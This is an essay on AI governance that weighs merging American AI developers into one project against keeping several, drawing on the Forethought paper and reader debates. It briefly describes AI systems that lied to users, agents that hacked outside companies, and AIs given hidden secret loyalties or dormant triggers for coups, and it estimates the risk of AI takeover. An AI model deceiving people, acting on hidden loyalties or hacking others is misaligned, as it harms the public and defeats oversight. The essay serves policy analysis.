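After predicting mergers, Kokotajlo's group proposed an alternative, Plan A, in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list, not another prediction. As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither had to race out of fear of what the other was doing. That openness could also spread research ideas between the two countries, so such a plan would need to limit training as well to slow AI development.

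## One Western project or several: speed against concentration of control

Plan A would leave the American AI companies separate. In a December 2024 Forethought paper, updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether merging them into a single Western AGI project would be better. Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would leave too few people in control of the technology. They call the paper a rough research note and think nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

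Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean that only one project does pre-training, the first stage of building a model. A government could do this by merging the developers or shutting down all but the leader. Several companies would still count as separate projects even if each needed permission for every large training run. "Western" mostly means American here, because Hadshar and Davidson expect no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China and treat Google DeepMind as effectively American.

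### How merging concentrates control

Developers' shares of compute give a rough measure of how much a merger would concentrate control. One divided by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equal-sized developers that would be just as concentrated. For the five big American developers in December 2025, that number is about 4.5, and merging all five would reduce it to one.

Hadshar and Davidson identify three ways in which a single Western project would gain power. It would have more resources than any separate company. It would also have no rivals to watch it, whereas engineers at a competing laboratory know enough to recognise false safety claims and have a commercial reason to expose them. Finally, without competition, it would have less reason to show customers that its AI serves them and not its owners.

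The public would also lose access to the best models. Competition brings better products to more people sooner and at lower prices, but a monopoly could sell its older models at a high price and keep the newest for itself. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that people could wait a few years for the benefits. Hadshar answered that even a short period in which only a few people had the most advanced AI would make totalitarianism more likely.

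Competition doesn't strictly guarantee access. In the replies to the Forethought paper, another reader imagined five equal developers that would each have to spend $10 million before selling anything. A sole seller would make $100 million, but two or more would drive prices down until none recovered the $10 million. If each developer decided at random, with odds that made selling and not selling equally attractive, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them sold. The reader conceded that this was unlikely.

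Third, the project would grow closer to the government. The president could pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to resources unrelated to AI and become less independent.

How much a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. If one company was going to dominate anyway, a merger would add little. A merger could even spread power more widely if separate American companies would have pulled far enough ahead for the United States to dominate China, and if bureaucracy slowed the merged project enough to prevent this. Hadshar and Davidson mention this possibility but put little weight on it.

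### How one project could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, examines the most extreme danger, that a small group could use AI to seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the group might not need their cooperation.

The group could use AI systems that openly obey its leader, or it could have sole access to AI good enough at hacking, planning or weapons design. It could also build a secret loyalty into an AI, a bias that users can't see. The AI might then give advice that subtly favours a few people, or behave normally until it receives a hidden signal.

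A single project can more easily keep exclusive access to its best model, because it has no competitors to lose customers to. A company with competitors has to sell something close to its best model to keep its customers, so other people have comparable systems to defend themselves with.

Secret loyalties would also be harder to find in a single project. If four outside laboratories each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one would notice is 76%. That estimate is optimistic, because competitors can test each other's products but can't normally inspect the weights. Competition can also make the problem worse, as Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge, since a chief executive in a close race can more easily justify skipping checks.

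### Racing at home and abroad

The first argument for merging American AI companies into one project is that racing each other gives them a reason to neglect safety work that might put them behind. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would reduce this pressure, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Companies also sometimes compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems.

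Regulation is much less effective against the race between countries. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), governments can sometimes control a race to the bottom with rules, but this is hard beyond their own borders. Merging the American projects would therefore end the race that American law could have restrained, but not the race with China.

It might also make that race worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares private companies, national projects and an American-led allied project, and warns that other countries might fear that a national project threatens their security and sovereignty.

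However, a merged industry would be easier to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that slowing or halting American progress would require agreement among fewer developers. A project that decided its own strategy was too dangerous could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

In 2026 the companies showed some willingness to slow down without merging. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed this within days. A voluntary White House accord followed, but no company has yet had a great deal to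 gain by breaking it.

The Townhall column also proposes that each developer use at least 75% of its compute to serve customers. One estimate puts the present share below 40%. If all the remaining compute went to research, the research share would fall from about 60% to 25%, and research would slow by about 30% at λ = 0.4. The rule would not require a merger, but it would reduce the American lead unless China did the same.

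### One good project or one bad one

Even without racing, several projects might be more dangerous than one. A reader of the Forethought paper compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe balls. If one unsafe system could do irreparable harm, people should draw as few balls as possible. If each draw carries a 5% risk, the chance of disaster is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

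Davidson replied that one responsible laboratory might help the others, either by finding a reliable way to control advanced AI and sharing it, or by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces systems that seek power. If five laboratories each had an independent two-in-five chance of finding a reliable method, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. A merged project might have a better chance than any single laboratory because it would have more researchers and chips, but its chance would have to be more than twice as high to match the five combined.

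The reader saw a 75% chance that sharing such a method would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that a company would give its competitors something so valuable. The reader and Davidson also disagreed about how much damage one bad system could do while good ones existed. The reader thinks attackers have the advantage, since a few terrorists can kill many people and threatening someone's family can be enough to control them. Davidson expects the good projects to matter more now and for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

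Later evidence shifted Davidson's view slightly. In 2025 the reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the reader, had used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened the hope that customers would punish unsafe companies, and other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

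### Stealing the weights

One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it would probably have government help and more money to protect them. A reader of the Forethought paper illustrated the first point with made-up odds. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a merged project. If they have to divide their effort among three companies, their chance against each one falls to a third, but they still have a 70% chance of stealing the weights from at least one. The three companies together would be as safe as the merged project only if the chance against each fell to about 21%.

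This calculation assumes that a theft from the weakest company is as harmful as one from the strongest. Hadshar also objected that security should be judged by whether it is good enough, not by which arrangement is safer. She expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects at the fourth and perhaps the fifth level of a commonly used five-level scale, whose top level is meant to withstand the most determined state attacks.

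A merged project could also be harder to guard if it grew. Hadshar imagined the government replacing three laboratories of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000 people in order to beat China. Spies would then have more than three times as many people to recruit or deceive.

Another reader thought the paper should have compared projects at the same level of capability, rather than in the same year. A merged project might attract more spies in a given year because its models were better, but separate companies would eventually build equally good models. In this reader's view, the weights would be worth the same to a thief at that point, and a merged project would protect them better. Reaching that level sooner would be a separate disadvantage of merging.

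Hadshar answered that the weights might be worth the same after a merger, but China would try harder to steal them because the merger would persuade Chinese leaders that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States wanted to dominate China. She accepted one correction, and the paper now describes a stronger "motivation" to steal instead of a stronger incentive. The motivation would probably be weaker if the government merged the companies to make AI safe, but she thought a merger to beat China much more likely.

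Better security would probably do more to keep the weights from terrorists and smaller states than from China, which has more skilled spies and more reason to keep trying.

### Spending a lead on caution

A faster project could slow down later and still stay ahead. Suppose that the leading American company would reach human-level AI in month 36 and its Chinese rival in month 42, and that merging the American developers would save 12 months. The merged project would reach human-level AI in month 24, which is 18 months before the Chinese rival. It could then pause for nine months to test its system, with help from human-level AI. When it resumed in month 33, it would still be nine months ahead of the Chinese rival and three months ahead of when the American company would have reached human-level AI alone.

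China could respond by merging its own developers. If its largest developer's compute grows fourfold a year, a pool with twice that developer's compute would gain China six months, and one with four times as much would gain it a year.

| | American lead on reaching human-level AI | After a nine-month American pause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its developers | 6 months | 3 months behind |
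| Only the United States merges | 18 months | 9 months ahead |
| Both merge and China gains 6 months | 12 months | 3 months ahead |
| Both merge and China gains 12 months | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| Both merge, China gains 12 months and reorganising costs the United States 6 | None | 9 months behind |

When both countries gain a year, the American project has no more time for caution than the separate company had. Both countries also reach human-level AI a year sooner, so legislators and safety researchers everywhere have a year less to prepare.

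Theft would shorten the lead further. If China had an even chance of stealing the finished model and so catching up completely, an 18-month lead would shrink to nine months on average, and a nine-month pause would use up that average lead.

A project with a lead may not use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if it had more time to do so. The decision also depends on how large officials think the lead is, and they can misjudge it. In the late 1950s, American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was well ahead.

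### Whether one project would be slower

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, told Hadshar and Davidson on LessWrong that they had missed the most important point, that a merger would probably slow AI progress massively. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where he said many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century. A tokamak holds hot gas in a ring with magnets and works better the larger it is, so the money went to a few huge machines, and better designs may never have had a chance.

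Another reader thought that Wentworth had reversed cause and effect. In this reader's view, fusion was hard because good magnets, materials and electronics did not yet exist, and the difficulty led governments to combine their efforts. A third replied that roughly half of today's private fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, and that some of the necessary materials had been available for decades. The case at least suggests that a merged project might fund one expensive approach and leave too little for the others, although AI has customers who can pay for alternatives and fusion had none.

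Asked whether centralisation had slowed the atomic bomb, Wentworth said that basically no Western groups had been working on one before the Manhattan Project. He exaggerated, since university laboratories had already started, but he was right that most of the speed came from deciding to build a bomb at all.

Davidson answered that the paper did mention bureaucracy and lost innovation, but only as reasons why a merger might not increase the American lead. Wentworth saw the slowdown as a benefit, because it would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Davidson called that reasonable but did not want a delay that also made the project less competent, since people would need to set priorities well during the transition to advanced AI. A delay that affected only the United States would also let China catch up.

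Poor management could slow a merged project even if nobody objected to its plans. Another comment under the Forethought paper lists more than a dozen small choices that affect a laboratory's pace, from hiring and promotion to fixing failed training runs. The best-run of several competing companies would probably make these choices better than a single project would. If otherwise equal laboratories typically differed in pace by about 20%, the best of four would be about 20% faster than the average. At λ = 0.4, a merged project of average quality would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the best company, instead of 1.7 times.

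Typical differences between laboratories would have to exceed 50% to cancel the gain completely. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow AI down than to speed it up, but said she might change her mind if the project had much more compute than any company. The five American developers together had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, which is probably enough to outweigh ordinary bad management.

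A merged project could also pay AI researchers less, because it would be their only employer, and charge its customers more. One reader expected this to bring AGI sooner. The extra money would matter less now that investors are willing to pay for nearly all the chips the leading companies can get.

### Keeping a single project in check

Hadshar and Davidson describe a project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access to the public. A reply under the paper calls this a "Pre-Training Project" and suggests more than five such companies, so that none could charge monopoly prices. The project could not use its best AI or its profits to influence politics, and American developers would not race to train the largest model.

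Hadshar and Davidson would add limits on the project's ties to the government and require it to disclose its AI's capabilities and risks. The law could also bar the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying.

They think these safeguards are weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that withholds a good model from customers loses them to a rival, regardless of government policy. A project that breaks its own rules loses nothing unless someone enforces them, and by then it might have more capable AI than the people responsible for enforcement. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan nearly robust enough to solve this.

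Competition would also be hard to restore. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a government project might control so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. A legislature that discovered abuse after five years could dissolve the project but would have to rebuild an industry. The report also warns that a careless or insecure project might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

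*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the rules for such a project as perhaps "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history". It suggests that having several projects could remove much of the worry about a single dominant one.

Separate companies need safeguards too, because one of them might automate its research first and leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, and a requirement that it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra chips.

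If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the competitors would be at most about 11 months behind. If algorithms improved ten times as fast during a takeoff, the competitors would be only about two months behind. The rule would therefore bring competitors closest in time when the leader was moving fastest, though a tenfold gap in effective compute might matter more by then. The rule would also give thieves more copies of the weights to steal.

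A coalition could combine some of the advantages of one project and several. One reader pointed to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, for several AGI projects to work together but train their models on their own clusters. This would avoid a single dominant AGI, but the coalition would gain little from larger training runs because its members would not pool their chips.

### What could change the answer

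Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on how likely they think AI is to escape human control and take over. They put that risk below 10%, lower than many people who work on the subject. Suppose a merger cut the risk by a fifth but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and both outcomes were equally bad. If the takeover risk was 10%, the merger would remove two points of risk and add three. If it was 40%, the merger would remove eight points and add three, making it well worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson had not modelled this trade-off.

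A higher estimate of the risk would not by itself settle whether to merge the companies. Hadshar replied to one reader that a merger might provoke China and make a takeover more likely, in which case greater fear of AI would be a reason to keep the companies separate.

They list other ways they could be wrong. The government may be unable to write rules that restrain several companies or to protect them from spies. China may not have enough chips to speed up in response to an American merger. Someone may also design a single project that sells its models widely and can't be used for a coup.

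Aschenbrenner and others think a single project is inevitable, which would make the comparison pointless. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if a government is certain to merge the companies, it should do so well and early, but they doubt that a merger is certain. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Anthropic already takes in more than it spends on compute while competing with OpenAI, so the market can probably support two companies for now. Trillion-dollar training runs might change that.

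Some readers worried more about who would run a project than about its design. One thought President Trump would choose someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and considered this reason enough not to start one soon. Hadshar and Davidson expect the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter much more than the number of projects. Good versions of both would tend to be possible at the same time, because each depends on a competent government. Officials who could not regulate five companies would probably also struggle to supervise a single project that combined them.
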